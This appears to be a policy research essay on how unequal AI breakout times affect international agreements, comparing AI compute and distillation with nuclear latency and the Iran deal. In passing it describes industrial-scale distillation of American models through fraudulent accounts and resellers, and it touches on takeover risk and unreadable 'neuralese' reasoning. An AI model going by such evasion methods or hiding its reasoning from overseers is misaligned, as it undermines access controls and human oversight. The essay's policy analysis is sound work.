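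A different measure has also risen. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reports that contributors to Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, completed very demanding pieces of code on about 8% of working days in the second quarter of 2026, up from 2% a year earlier.

With equal chips, two states could run similar numbers of AI researchers, but the state with the better model would get more research done. It could use that research to improve its methods and train a still better model. Epoch AI expects that this could widen the gap between American and Chinese models even if the gap in compute stayed the same. The need to divide work among millions of AI researchers and combine their results may limit how fast the advantage grows.

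### Models and methods in reserve

A state may also have advantages that it isn't using when the agreement begins. Leading laboratories have stronger models than the ones they have released, and a state could use a secret model to train others as well as to shorten its breakout directly. Epoch AI thinks it plausible that OpenAI's "mini" models have several times fewer parameters (a model's adjustable numbers) than the large models used to train them. Yet in comparisons, people preferred GPT-5 to its mini version only 56% of the time. A state with a large secret model might therefore make a smaller version that is almost as good, and run several times as many copies on the chips it was allowed to keep.

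The other reserve consists of methods that researchers have found but do not use. Under Plan A, companies could continue to study new methods but would have to publish them, and an international consortium would decide which were too dangerous to use. Forethought warns that a state breaking the agreement could adopt all the banned methods at once and gain a large advantage almost immediately. The advantage would probably take longer to arrive where a method requires a new model, since a large training run can take about three months. But the state would still skip the years of research behind the methods, and the reserve would grow as long as the agreement lasted.

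### Distillation

Chip limits would not stop the follower from using distillation, which means training its models on the answers of stronger ones. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) describes one such project, based on a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese documents. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with another OpenAI model, and used the resulting 10,750 examples in two languages to train a model from the Chinese company Alibaba.

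A developer that has collected the original model's answers can reuse them without further access to the model. Cutting off a follower when it breaks out would therefore not stop it from using the answers it had already saved.

Epoch AI tentatively concludes that distillation can shrink a tenfold gap in compute by a factor of several but not close it. In the A and B example, a fourfold saving in compute would cancel out A's better methods, but only while B was reproducing what A's released models could already do. To pass A, B would still need its own research. Distillation therefore matters more for catching up with the frontier than for reaching a danger threshold well beyond it, and the follower can't distil a model it can't access.

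Small models trained on a larger model's answers also lack much of its knowledge. When DeepSeek trained other models on R1's answers, one with 32 billion parameters scored 62% on a test of graduate-level science and one with 1.5 billion scored 34%, compared with 72% for R1.

On 8 September 2026, three American security agencies, including the National Security Agency, accused six Chinese companies (DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI) of distilling American models on an industrial scale. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* reports that the agencies called distillation "the core, not merely a supplement" of how these companies build models. The agencies described fraudulent accounts and resellers that hid where requests came from. They thought the Chinese government was probably aware of the campaigns, but did not accuse it of directing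 them. According to Just Security, Anthropic had earlier reported that three of the companies used more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts for over 16 million exchanges with Claude.

The next day, China's commerce ministry rejected the accusations as groundless. Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026) quotes its spokesperson as calling distillation a common practice that American companies also use, including on Chinese models. The ministry offered to discuss AI with the United States on equal terms but promised countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese companies.

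The two sides also disagree about how much distillation has helped. An American official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several, alongside better engineering, algorithms and data. If Washington is right, China would fall considerably further behind once American companies stopped releasing new models or blocked distillation campaigns. If the other account is right, China's breakout time depends mostly on skills it would keep.

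### Ban, publish or guard?

An agreement could deal with unequal methods by banning some research, publishing all of it or letting each state guard its own.

The MIRI proposal, by Scher and colleagues, would ban some research because better methods would undermine its limit on training runs. To enforce the ban, inspectors would interview researchers and use reports from whistleblowers, among other methods.

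Plan A calls for publishing the research. The *AI 2040 transparency plan* compares full publication with publishing an edited version, guarding the methods, and stopping large-scale research. It recommends full publication, partly because outsiders could then check whether a new model was safe. It also predicts that companies would put less effort into finding new methods if they couldn't keep them to themselves.

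Suppose A and B still have equal chips, and breakout would still take A 12 months and B 24. During the agreement, A's researchers could make its methods another four times as efficient while B's find nothing new. Each state needs four months in total to detect and respond to a breakout.

| In months | A's breakout time | B's breakout time | B's margin watching A | A's margin watching B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
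| Both obey a research ban | 12 | 24 | +8 | +20 |
| A publishes its methods | 6 | 6 | +2 | +2 |
| A guards its methods | 6 | 24 | +2 | +20 |

If A publishes its methods, the gap closes because A's margin shrinks. B's margin stays the same, since A can use the methods whether or not it publishes them. Publication still helps B, which learns what methods A has and can therefore estimate A's breakout time better. If B has to respond by racing, it also needs six months instead of 24.

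Publication would therefore put the follower in a much stronger position if the agreement collapsed. Forethought thinks China might well win a race that followed Plan A, because it would have American methods as well as its own industrial strength. But it also believes the plan would reduce the risk of an AI takeover by more than it increased the risk of Chinese domination. *Total research transparency would be nice*, by a staff member of the AI evaluator METR, is sympathetic to publication but concedes that the United States would have to give up much of its lead, and its companies would have to give up nearly all their valuable secrets.

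B would still need time to catch up after publication. Working from limited public information, a small academic team took about seven months to come close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. Complete instructions should shorten that, but B would still have to train new models. A would keep any lead it had in models unless it handed those over too.

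Guarding methods preserves the leader's advantage only if the security works. Plan A's own comparison gives only a "maybe" on whether an approach designed for secrecy would protect the methods against the most capable states. The security would also have to cover people who change jobs. Successful secrecy is the worst outcome in the table for the follower, because A can break out quickly and B can neither see how quickly nor keep up in a race.

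Only the ban leaves both states with comfortable margins, but it is the hardest option to verify. If A secretly continued its research, the actual breakout times would be those in the bottom row, while B would believe they were those in the top row. Forethought argues that a strict limit on training runs would make a ban less necessary, because methods improve more slowly when runs can't grow. Under Plan A, where training runs would continue to grow, it doubts that anyone could hold back new methods for long. For example, at the scale of 2026, even a badly built Transformer would outperform an LSTM so clearly that researchers could hardly miss the difference.

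The states could also choose which methods to develop. Forethought suggests favouring methods that work well only with large numbers of chips, and tailoring software to the hardware in approved data centres so that it would run badly elsewhere. Two states with equally large stocks of chips could then share their methods without much helping a hidden project or a third state with few chips.

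## What happens when breakout times change during the agreement?

An agreement that works when the states sign it may stop working two years later, even if neither cheats. Factories keep making chips, so each state could break out faster each month. A government that expects to be less able to respond later may decide to act while it still can.

### Why a declining state may act early

This is a commitment problem, in which a bargain fails because a party that will be stronger later cannot bind itself now not to exploit that strength. Fearon (1995) used it to explain preventive wars in *Rationalist Explanations for War*. War destroys things that both sides want, so some peaceful settlement would always leave both better off than fighting. But no court or police force can hold a state to the settlement once that state has grown stronger.

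In a hypothetical example, two states share benefits worth 100 a year for ten years. If they fight, the war destroys a fifth of the remaining benefits and the winner takes the rest. The declining state would have a 60% chance of winning a war now and a 20% chance a year from now.

| Declining state's choice | What it can expect over ten years |
|---|---|
| Fight now | 60% × 80% × 1,000 = 480 |
| Wait a year | At most 100 + 324 = 424 |

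The most that the rising state could give up at once is 100, the whole of the first year's benefits. After the first year, it could get 80% × 80% × 900 = 576 by fighting. It would never settle for less, so only 324 of the later benefits remain for the declining state. The declining state can therefore get at most 424 from peace, and it does better to fight now, even though war leaves the two states with 800 in total and peace would leave them with 1,000. Both would prefer a peaceful split of, say, 580 for the declining state and 420 for the rising state, but the rising state would break it after the first year.

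Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, gave the general condition. Bargaining breaks down when power shifts by more in one period than the two sides would save by not fighting. In the example, if the declining state's chance of winning fell only to 40%, that state could get up to 568 by waiting. A loss of 10 percentage points a year for four years would not start a war either. A sudden change is therefore more dangerous than a gradual one of the same size.

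Both states in these models know each other's strength and motives perfectly, so even inspections that removed all uncertainty would not solve the problem. Fearon argues that the declining state fears the peace it will have to accept once its rival is stronger, even if it expects no attack. In 1914, German leaders accepted a serious risk of war partly because Russian military power was growing. Russia might have liked to promise restraint in the Balkans, but once stronger, it would have been tempted to push harder there, whatever its motives.

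In both models the rising state wants peace, because it gains by waiting. Monteiro and Debs (2018) point out in *An Economic Theory of War* that this doesn't always hold. Germany and Japan were weak but rising before the Second World War, and both went to war. A leader therefore can't assume that a rising follower will keep waiting.

### When the follower grows, and when the leader does

In an AI agreement, acting early could mean breaking the limits, sabotaging the rival's data centres or, at worst, going to war. In *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, Delaney applies Fearon's argument to superintelligence. Delaney thinks a state that developed superintelligence alone would more likely than not gain a decisive advantage. Other states could accept a rival's superintelligence if the rival could guarantee to share the benefits, but a state with a decisive advantage could break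 any promise. Delaney suggests looking for ways to make these promises credible, such as better lie detection or AI systems that refuse to help their own country subjugate others.

One reader replied that the chance of a decisive advantage was below 10%, since overcoming a rival's nuclear forces would be extremely hard. Fearon's more recent work on AI supports that reply. If the reader is right, the coming shift in power is smaller than Delaney fears and a war would do more harm than it could prevent, so a declining state should wait.

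If the follower builds its own chip factories, the leader is the declining state. Suppose the follower could break out in 24 months and the leader needs four months to detect and respond, which leaves the leader a margin of 20 months. If quadrupling the follower's chips halves its breakout time, as Gan's assumption about compute implies, three quadruplings would cut the breakout time to 12, 6 and then 3 months, and the leader's margin to 8, 2 and then minus 1. The leader would still be safe after the second quadrupling, but it would have strong reason to stop the third, for example by cutting off chipmaking equipment or leaving the agreement. The follower could promise to use the new chips only for civilian purposes, but it could later use the same chips for a forbidden project.

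China's output could grow on that scale. Epoch AI's optimistic calculation for 2030 amounts to about two quadruplings of Huawei's 2026 output.

If the leader's compute grows, the follower's position gets worse. A leader that could break out in six months would need only three after quadrupling its chips. A follower that needs four months to detect and respond would have had two months to spare before the change, but would be a month too late after it. The follower is too slow to fix this by breaking out first, but it could refuse to renew the agreement, hide chips or prepare to sabotage the leader.

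Compute may also grow on both sides, and then both parties can lose response time, unlike in the war example, where one state's loss of power was the other's gain. Each party then has more to gain by going first. Fearon compares such a situation to two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace than fight, but would each most like to shoot the other in the back. Repeated dealings don't help them, because the one who is shot can't retaliate. Powell shows that this is also a problem of shifting power, because a state that decides not to strike first gives its rival the advantage of striking first.

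### How long would Gan's agreement last?

Gan modeled a timeline for this problem in which a pause freezes the capability gap but not the time the leader has to respond, because compute keeps doubling every six months.

| Month of the pause in which the follower starts to cheat | Catch-up time | Findings per month needed to deter it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 months | 0.032 |
| 6 | 10.25 months | 0.037 |
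| 12 | 8.61 months | 0.045 |
| 18 | 7.10 months | 0.054 |
| 24 | 5.74 months | 0.067 |

The two states will pay for at most 0.056 findings a month, and at that rate deterrence requires a response window of at least 6.89 months. The catch-up time falls to 6.89 months at month 18.9. From then on, deterring the follower costs more than the agreement is worth, even though the follower is exactly as far behind as it was on the first day.

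Diffusion slows this decline because having more chips doesn't help the follower learn from the leader any faster. After 24 months the catch-up time is 48% of its starting value, whereas it would be 28% if the follower relied only on its own research.

The date changes a great deal with the assumptions:

| Change to the main example | Last month in which the agreement can hold |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
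| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Both states do the same safety research | 25.5 |
| The leader needs one month to restart | 14.8 |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The states are equal, and a 12-month lead is decisive | 12.4 |
| The follower's own research runs at 27% of the leader's speed instead of 13% | 8.0 |
| The same, at 42% | 2.5 |

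With cheaper monitoring, the end of the pause limits how late a follower can start cheating and still catch up. In Gan's 36-month pause, a follower that began cheating after month 31.8 could not catch up before the leader restarted on schedule.

Under matched safety research, each state commits to as much safety research as the other and lets inspectors check it. This leaves the catch-up time unchanged but makes the agreement itself safer. Gan's simulations suggested that it would cut the remaining risk of catastrophe by about a third. When he applied that cut to the game, the states gained more from keeping the agreement and needed a response window of only 5.44 months instead of 6.89.

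The last two rows may be the most relevant to China. Judging by its share of compute, its own research would run at about 38% of the American speed, which would put the last month at around 4.

Gan's main example also kept the follower's time to respond to the leader at 12 months. This is a generous assumption because the leader's chips multiply too. When he let that time shrink as compute grew, and treated 12 months of full-speed progress by the leader as decisive, the last month fell to 12.4, the same as for equal states.

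The leader's threat to restart may support an agreement only between an earliest and a latest date. With an 80% chance of catastrophe in a race, the threat becomes credible only after 6.1 months, and monitoring becomes too expensive after month 10.4, which leaves about four months. If the chance is 28%, the threat is credible from the start, but the agreement is worth so little to the states that it lasts only until month 0.1, or month 5.3 if monitoring costs half as much.

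The direction of these results is more reliable than the dates. If a follower's compute grows while the leader stands still, its catch-up time must fall. The exact months depend on invented payoffs and an invented cost of monitoring. They depend much less on the pace of AI progress. When Gan doubled the time the leader would need to climb his capability scale, the result only moved from month 18.9 to month 19.1. He also assumed that companies would keep buying chips at the same rate after their governments stopped capability research. Companies would still have customers to serve, but they would have one less reason to expand.

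### What Plan A would do to breakout times

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* presents Plan A as a recommendation, not a prediction. The plan would deliberately let compute grow but delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Software progress would largely stop around 2030, and frontier development would pause for five years in 2035, when AI had reached the level of top human experts.

In July 2026, Forethought compared the growing stock of chips to dry tinder piled up beside a fire. Under the plan, compute grows about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. By the AI Futures Project's own estimate, each tenfold increase in compute makes a takeoff (in which AI systems rapidly improve their successors) five times faster. A takeoff that would have lasted a year without the plan would therefore take about two weeks if the agreement failed in 2033 (25 times faster), and less than a day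 if it failed in 2040 (about 600 times faster).

These speeds are probably too high. A reader of Forethought's post objected that some steps in research take a fixed time, however many chips a project has. If such steps made up a tenth of a one-year takeoff, the takeoff would last at least five weeks. The speed-ups would then be about 7 and 10 times instead of 25 and 600. Gan's assumption about compute also gives lower figures: 10 times in 2033 and 100 times in 2040.

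Even five weeks would be too short for the states in the first example, which needed three months to detect a violation and one month to respond. Neither state could stop the other in time, so it would hardly matter which could break out faster. Forethought adds that more companies and countries would own enough compute for a rapid takeoff as the 2030s went on, so more parties would need monitoring, with less time to detect a violation.

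How much this matters depends on how dangerous an ordinary race would be. Forethought concedes that if such a race is 99% likely to kill everyone, little is lost when a failed agreement makes it faster. But if the race is 10% likely to kill everyone, and scarce compute would prevent a rapid takeoff, the plan could make things much worse.

Plan A would also make the United States a declining state. Its share of the world's compute would fall from 80% before the agreement to 35% by 2040, while China's would rise from 8% to 20%. By Gan's rule, China's research speed would rise from about 32% of the American speed to 76%, before counting the American methods that the plan would publish.

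Plan A includes something like the remedy Fearon describes, in which a rising state gives up part of its new strength so that its rival has less reason to attack. European powers that gained territory sometimes accepted compensating gains by others for this purpose. Under the plan, each country would keep some chips in "cold storage", in roughly the same proportions as before the agreement. If the agreement failed, the two sides would destroy the other data centres and fall back on these stocks. This would restore the American advantage in chips, but not in methods.

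### More chips or better methods?

The plan's supporters want AI to keep improving during the slowdown, because better AI could help with safety research, but they prefer that the improvement come from more chips rather than new methods. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, by one of the plan's co-authors, gives three reasons. New methods either leak to covert projects or require so much secrecy that outsiders couldn't check safety. Governments can count and guard chips. Developers with spare compute can use methods that are less efficient but safer. For example, they could stay with models that reason in readable text and ban "neuralese", which is reasoning in internal numbers that people can't read.

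The co-author accepts that the extra chips could make a failed agreement more dangerous than no slowdown at all, which is why the plan relies on being able to destroy them. A colleague on the project put the chance that the agreement would break down or seriously degrade in its first ten years at about 50%. If the yearly risk were constant, the chance of this happening within three years would be 19%, and by then compute would have grown 100-fold.

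Growth also makes hidden chips a bigger problem. The same post's central estimate is that a competent Chinese covert project could divert 0.5% of the world's compute. If inspectors kept missing that share, the hidden chips would equal half the 2030 stock by 2033 and 50 times that stock by 2040. To keep covert compute below a fixed amount, inspectors would have to account for an ever larger percentage of all chips. They might manage it, because tracking new chips from the factory is easier than finding old ones.

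Forethought leans toward the reverse, in which states stop making AI chips and let AI improve slowly through better methods, mainly because this choice is easier to undo. If better methods turned out to be too dangerous, the states could start making chips again, although that would take time. If they had allowed chip production instead, they would have to destroy data centres and factories worth huge sums to change course. But stopping chip production would require the states to start with less capable AI, and methods would still leak. Forethought isn't sure which approach is safer.

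Better methods also shorten breakout times. Gundlach and colleagues tentatively project that methods would double in efficiency about every 13 months if training runs can't grow. Gan's compute doubles every six months, so under Forethought's approach, better methods would shorten response times about half as fast as Gan's compute growth. However, a sudden breakthrough in methods would be the kind of large, rapid shift that is dangerous under Powell's condition, and other states would find a breakthrough harder to see than a new factory.

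A third possibility is to limit both the growth of compute and research on methods. If compute and methods both stayed fixed, Gan's catch-up time would stay constant for as long as the states kept the agreement. Slower compute growth would help even without a ban on research, according to *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025), which studies the length of the tasks that AI systems can complete, or their time horizons. In their model, spending on compute also drives the discovery of new methods, so time horizons grow in proportion to compute, and would grow half as fast if compute did. But the model excludes a takeoff driven by software alone, which is the danger that worries Forethought most.

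A limit on growth would leave the follower permanently behind in chips, and restarting idle factories would remain a slow way to break out.

### Reviews, deadlines and notice

If compute does keep growing, the agreement's terms could change with it, because a fixed standard for inspections becomes too weak. In Gan's example, inspectors must find any violation within a year, which is adequate at the start of his pause. But if the follower began cheating in month 12, it would pass the leader 8.61 months later, so inspectors who found out after ten months would meet the standard and still be too late. Each review would therefore have to shorten the permitted detection time, and the states would have to agree in advance to pay for more inspections.

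The states could also restart earlier. In Gan's main example, a follower that began to cheat in month 18.9 would catch up with the leader in month 25.8. If both states planned to restart by then, a follower that began cheating any later could not catch up in time, and the monitoring that deters earlier cheating would be affordable. A shorter pause might reduce safety only slightly. In Gan's simulations, the chance of catastrophe is 80% in a race, 7% after a 24-month mutual pause and 2.3% after a 36-month one. But the chance after a 24-month pause is 79% if the follower's climb remains dangerous after the leader reaches the top of the scale.

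A known end date is a problem because the race would resume with about 20 times as much compute as at the start. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, by Lennart Finke, also warns that developers who expected an agreement to lapse would use its last months to prepare.

Finke proposes a five-year agreement, during which a new organisation would work out when it was safe to relax the limits. If the parties could not accept its conditions, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. A party could also withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice.

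Finke chose a four-month notice period for withdrawal in case a state outside the agreement bought enough chips for a training run at the agreed limit and began building a data centre. The fastest such build took about four months, so signatories could give notice when construction began and be free of the limit by the time it finished. If data centres could be built faster, the notice period would have to be shorter. In a set of 86 international agreements, 28% had notice periods of four months or less. The 1991 START treaty on nuclear weapons required six months' notice, and its successor, New START, required three. Finke would drop the withdrawal clause if no outsider could develop frontier AI.

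Notice helps the other parties only if the state that wants to leave is honest, because a state that intends to cheat would not give notice. An honest state must keep obeying the limits for four months after giving notice, which is enough time for the others to prepare even if that state could break out in two months.

The rule could even protect a cheater. If a state that discovered a violation had to wait four months before restarting its own programme, it would have four fewer months in which to respond. In Gan's example, the agreement would then hold only until about month 4, instead of month 18.9. A treaty would therefore need to let a state respond immediately to a proven violation and keep the notice period for withdrawals on other grounds.

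## What happened when states differed in how fast they could build nuclear weapons?

Since the 1940s, states that could have built a nuclear bomb within months have coexisted with states that would have needed many years. Japan has long had a short breakout time, and nobody has used force to lengthen it. But Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear facilities when its breakout time became short.

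### How close is a state to a bomb?

A state has nuclear latency if it has not built a nuclear weapon but could build one quickly. It must first obtain fissile material (highly enriched uranium or plutonium), then make a weapon from it and fit the weapon to a missile or aircraft. Obtaining the fissile material is by far the hardest part, so researchers usually call a state latent if it can enrich uranium or reprocess spent reactor fuel to extract plutonium. In *Influence Without Arms* (2024), the political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann counted 33 countries that had developed one of these technologies, at about 250 sites. Only ten countries have built nuclear weapons.

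Thomas Schelling, an economist who studied nuclear strategy, suggested in the 1970s that analysts should ask how long a state would need to get a bomb, and not just whether it had one. Governments usually quote the time needed to make enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb, because inspectors can measure enrichment. Building a usable weapon would take longer. Estimates differ by a factor of four even for Japan, which is open to inspectors. In 1999, American military intelligence thought Japan could make a crude bomb within a year, while other analysts' estimates run from under six months to two years, according to Fuhrmann's chapter *The Logic of Latent Nuclear Deterrence*.

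### A treaty with unequal rights

The nuclear non-proliferation treaty, in force since 1970, openly gives its members unequal rights. The five states that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967 (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) could keep their weapons. All other members had to renounce nuclear weapons and accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). In return, they got access to civilian nuclear technology and a promise of disarmament negotiations. About 190 states have joined, so unequal rights do not in themselves prevent an agreement.

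The Non-Proliferation Treaty does little to equalise breakout times. Members may enrich uranium under inspection, come within weeks of a bomb and then withdraw with three months' notice. North Korea announced its withdrawal in January 2003 and tested a bomb in October 2006. The United States had known about North Korea's plutonium programme for years, early enough to act, but had no response it was willing to use. It had considered bombing the programme in 1994 but feared a war that would devastate South Korea.

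### Why Japan and not Iran?

Japan holds more than 8 tonnes of separated plutonium on its own territory, enough for about a thousand bombs by the IAEA's measure of 8 kilograms per bomb. Iran's most highly enriched uranium would have been enough for about ten. Stockpile size therefore doesn't explain why Iran was attacked rather than Japan.

Inspections explain part of the difference. Japan has long let inspectors see its plants, while Iran hid an enrichment plant at Natanz until an exile group revealed it in 2002. American intelligence agencies believe Iran also had a weapons programme until 2003. But between 2016 and 2018 Iran accepted inspections more intrusive than Japan's, and the United States still abandoned the deal that provided for them.

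Alliances also matter. American protection gives Japan less reason to build a bomb, and it makes attacking Japan very risky for China and North Korea, the rivals with most to fear from a Japanese bomb. But the United States doesn't tolerate latency in every ally. In the 1970s it pressed South Korea and Taiwan to give up reprocessing because it suspected they wanted weapons. Brazil has no American nuclear guarantee but still enriches uranium. In 1991 it and its old rival Argentina set up a joint agency to inspect each other's nuclear plants.

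Others' beliefs about a state's intentions seem to explain these cases best. In *U.S. Allies and Adversaries Are Attempting Nuclear Deterrence without Weapons*, Fuhrmann (2025) observed that nobody thinks Japan is racing to build a bomb, though everybody knows it could. By contrast, some American and Israeli officials were convinced that Iran wanted one. Such beliefs depend partly on alliances, openness and past conduct, but a handful of cases can't show how much each contributes.

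Japan's allies have also used its latency as a threat. Joe Biden, then vice-president, told Xi Jinping that if China did not help restrain North Korea, Japan might build nuclear weapons, and could do so "virtually overnight".

### How the 2015 deal gained a year

Natural uranium contains 0.7% uranium-235, the kind that sustains a chain reaction. Power-station fuel usually contains 3 to 5%, and weapons-grade uranium about 90%. Centrifuges raise the percentage by spinning uranium gas, and engineers measure the effort in separative work units:

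work = P × V(p) + T × V(t) − F × V(f), where V(x) = (2x − 1) ln(x/(1 − x)).

P, T and F are the kilograms of product, waste and starting material, and p, t and f are the fractions of uranium-235 in each. The IAEA counts 25 kilograms of uranium-235 as enough for one bomb, which is about 28 kilograms of uranium enriched to 90%. Producing that from natural uranium takes about 5,400 units if the waste contains 0.3% uranium-235. A state with plenty of uranium already enriched to 3.5%, a level suitable for power stations, needs only about 1,500 units if it leaves 0.7% in the waste, so more than two-thirds of the work is already done.

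Before the deal, Iran had about 10,000 centrifuges running and several tonnes of low-enriched uranium. The deal let it enrich with 5,060 centrifuges and keep 300 kilograms of uranium hexafluoride, the gas that goes into them, enriched to no more than 3.67%. That stock would supply only about a quarter of a bomb's worth of weapons-grade uranium, and Iran would have to make the rest from natural uranium. If each centrifuge does 0.9 units of work a year, the limits have roughly these effects:

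| Centrifuges running | Low-enriched stockpile | Time to enough uranium for one bomb |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | Several tonnes | 2 months |
| 5,060 | Several tonnes | 4 months |
| 10,000 | 300 kg | 6 months |
| 5,060 | 300 kg | 12 months |

The Obama administration estimated that Iran's breakout time was two or three months before the deal and at least a year under it. The rough calculation leaves out technical problems, which would slow a breakout, and the centrifuges in storage, which Iran could have reinstalled to speed it up.

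Neither the centrifuge limit nor the stockpile limit would have been enough alone. Both depended on the limit on enrichment level. With about 43 kilograms of uranium already enriched to 60%, Iran would need only about 90 more units of enrichment work to make enough material for a bomb, and even the 5,060 permitted centrifuges could do that in a week.

Inspectors monitored the enrichment plants continuously, so they would probably have noticed a breakout there within weeks. The other parties would have had most of a year to respond with sanctions or force. Inspectors also tracked centrifuge production and uranium mining to make a secret plant harder to supply.

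The one-year breakout time under the Iran nuclear deal was temporary. Restrictions on centrifuges were due to ease after ten years, and the stockpile limit was to end after fifteen. Barack Obama conceded that breakout time could shrink almost to zero in the deal's later years.

### After the American withdrawal

The United States left the Iran nuclear deal in May 2018, although the IAEA had repeatedly found that Iran was keeping within the deal's limits. It had fully restored its sanctions by November. The difference in speed hurt Iran, because the United States could withdraw sanctions relief within six months, while Iran needed years to rebuild its bargaining position.

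Iran waited a year and then began to exceed the limits. In 2021 it started enriching uranium to 60% and reduced inspectors' access. In July 2024 US Secretary of State Antony Blinken put Iran's breakout time at one or two weeks. Iran accumulated about 440 kilograms of near-weapons-grade uranium, which the Arms Control Association's *Trump Says U.S., Iran Close to Deal* describes as one of the main obstacles to a settlement in 2026.

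American intelligence agencies still judged in March 2025 that Iran was not building a weapon. Israel attacked Iran on 13 June, and the United States joined nine days later. The strikes destroyed or badly damaged all three of the enrichment plants known to be operating (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*). Iran has not let inspectors return to the bombed sites or told them what happened to its highly enriched uranium.

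The bombing also prevented inspectors from visiting a further enrichment plant at Isfahan. Iran had declared the plant on 12 June, and the visit was planned for the next day. According to a confidential IAEA report of November 2026, quoted in Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), the agency still does not know the plant's exact location or whether it contains nuclear material.

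The attack therefore removed most of Iran's known centrifuges but made a new breakout much harder to detect. Outsiders can't tell whether Iran is closer to weeks or years away from having enough enriched uranium for a bomb. If its 60% uranium survived, a hidden plant with about 170 advanced centrifuges, each doing five units of enrichment work a year, could enrich enough in about five weeks. If the uranium is buried beyond reach and there is no such plant, Iran may need years.

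Israel and the United States attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026. After a ceasefire in April, the United States and Iran signed a memorandum in June. Iran again promised not to develop nuclear weapons, and the two sides agreed at least to dilute Iran's enriched uranium under IAEA supervision (Davenport, 2026, *Fighting Mars U.S.-Iranian Pledges to End War, Restart Nuclear Talks*). They left enrichment to later talks. Donald Trump suggested he would accept a 15-year suspension, while Iran wanted a shorter one.

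They also disagreed about where the diluted uranium should go. Trump appeared to want it sent abroad, and Iran wanted to keep it. Diluting 440 kilograms of 60% enriched uranium to 3.67% with natural uranium would yield nearly 9 tonnes, more than 40 times what the 2015 deal allowed. With that stock and 5,060 centrifuges, Iran would have a breakout time of about four months, not a year.

Fighting soon resumed. Webindia123's *Iran-US negotiations stalled over uranium enrichment dispute, mediators warn of renewed conflict* (2026) reported on 21 November that the talks had stalled over the stockpile. According to Murphy, the only inspections in the previous quarter were at the undamaged Bushehr power station.

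Iran's short breakout time gave its enemies a motive to attack, but it had been short for several years before they did. By 2025 attacking had become less dangerous, because during 2024 Israel had badly weakened Hezbollah, Iran's ally in Lebanon, and destroyed much of Iran's air defence.

### Does latency deter or provoke?

Governments have used their ability to build nuclear weapons to threaten others in three ways. *The Logic of Latent Nuclear Deterrence* calls the first deterrence by proliferation, in which a state threatens to build a bomb. Spain did this in 1973, when it showed the US secretary of state, Henry Kissinger, a study of how quickly it could build one. In deterrence by delayed attack, a state threatens to build a bomb during a war and use it. In deterrence by doubt, a state leaves others wondering whether it already has a bomb. In the early 1990s, for example, the CIA thought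 there was an even chance that North Korea had one or two.

To test whether latency helps, Fuhrmann compared pairs of rival states between 1946 and 2010. He matched pairs in which one state acquired enrichment or reprocessing with similar pairs in which neither did, and used their votes at the United Nations to measure how their foreign policies changed afterwards. The rivals' policies became 8 to 12% more similar, for at least six years, if the latent state was not racing to build a bomb, and 10 to 32% less similar if it was. In further tests, latent states that showed restraint had fewer international crises, and their rivals were less likely to build nuclear weapons. Latent states that did not show restraint faced arms races and a significant risk of preventive attack.

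Voting at the United Nations is an indirect measure of deterrence, since rivals may also vote alike when relations improve for other reasons. Fuhrmann also had to classify what the latent state was doing, although his theory depends on what its rivals believed it was doing. Even Israeli officials have disagreed about Iran's intentions. He therefore gives more weight to his 20 case studies than to the statistics.

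The political scientists Mehta and Whitlark were more pessimistic in *The Benefits and Burdens of Nuclear Latency*. They compared measures of latency with a range of military and bargaining outcomes, and found that latency "invites coercion without producing deterrence". They expected latency to do Iran's economy and security more harm than good. Iran's later experience fits that forecast, though a single case isn't enough to confirm a statistical pattern.

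*Leveraging Latency* (Volpe 2023) studies whether weak states can use latency to win concessions from superpowers. Volpe argues that an intermediate level of latency is most useful, because a state far from a bomb can't make a convincing threat and a state very close to one can't convincingly promise to stop. Fuhrmann disagrees about states that are very close. He thinks being closer is better for deterrence, provided others believe in the state's restraint, but Volpe argues that they may stop believing in it. With a breakout time of a week or two, Iran would have found it hard to make any such promise convincing, particularly after inspectors had lost much of their access.

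The studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Fuhrmann separated restrained programmes from unrestrained ones, and an average over both could easily show no deterrence. Volpe studied whether latency wins concessions, rather than whether it prevents attacks. All three studies are consistent with latency being provocative, and the main dispute is whether restraint can reliably prevent that. After the attacks on Iran, Fuhrmann (2026), in *Does Latent Nuclear Deterrence Really Work?*, still considered Japan, Germany and the Netherlands well placed to benefit from latency. These countries are all American allies, so they are weak evidence for how latency would work between the United States and a rival.

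Nuclear latency also doesn't help a state that loses a war before it can finish a bomb. Iraq began a crash programme after invading Kuwait in August 1990 and hoped to have a weapon by April 1991, but an American-led coalition had driven it out of Kuwait by the end of February.

### Could the ability to rebuild replace the bomb?

In *The Abolition* (1984), the writer Jonathan Schell proposed that nuclear powers should dismantle their weapons but keep the ability to rebuild them. An aggressor would know that its victim could rearm and retaliate, so nobody would gain by starting a war. Accidental launches would be impossible because no weapon would be ready to fire.

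In a 2009 essay, *A World Without Nuclear Weapons?*, Schelling argued that such a world would be dangerous in a crisis. He imagined a dozen or so countries with plans to rebuild their weapons at short notice and to attack one another's nuclear facilities first. Whoever finished the first few bombs could coerce or disarm the rest, so each government would fear being second.

Unequal latency makes Schelling's objection stronger. If state A could rebuild in two weeks and state B in eight, and both began on the same day, A would have bombs for six weeks before B had any and could use that time to destroy B's plants. To avoid this, B would have to begin six weeks before A or attack A's plants while both were unarmed, and A would have reason to suspect either plan at the first sign of trouble.

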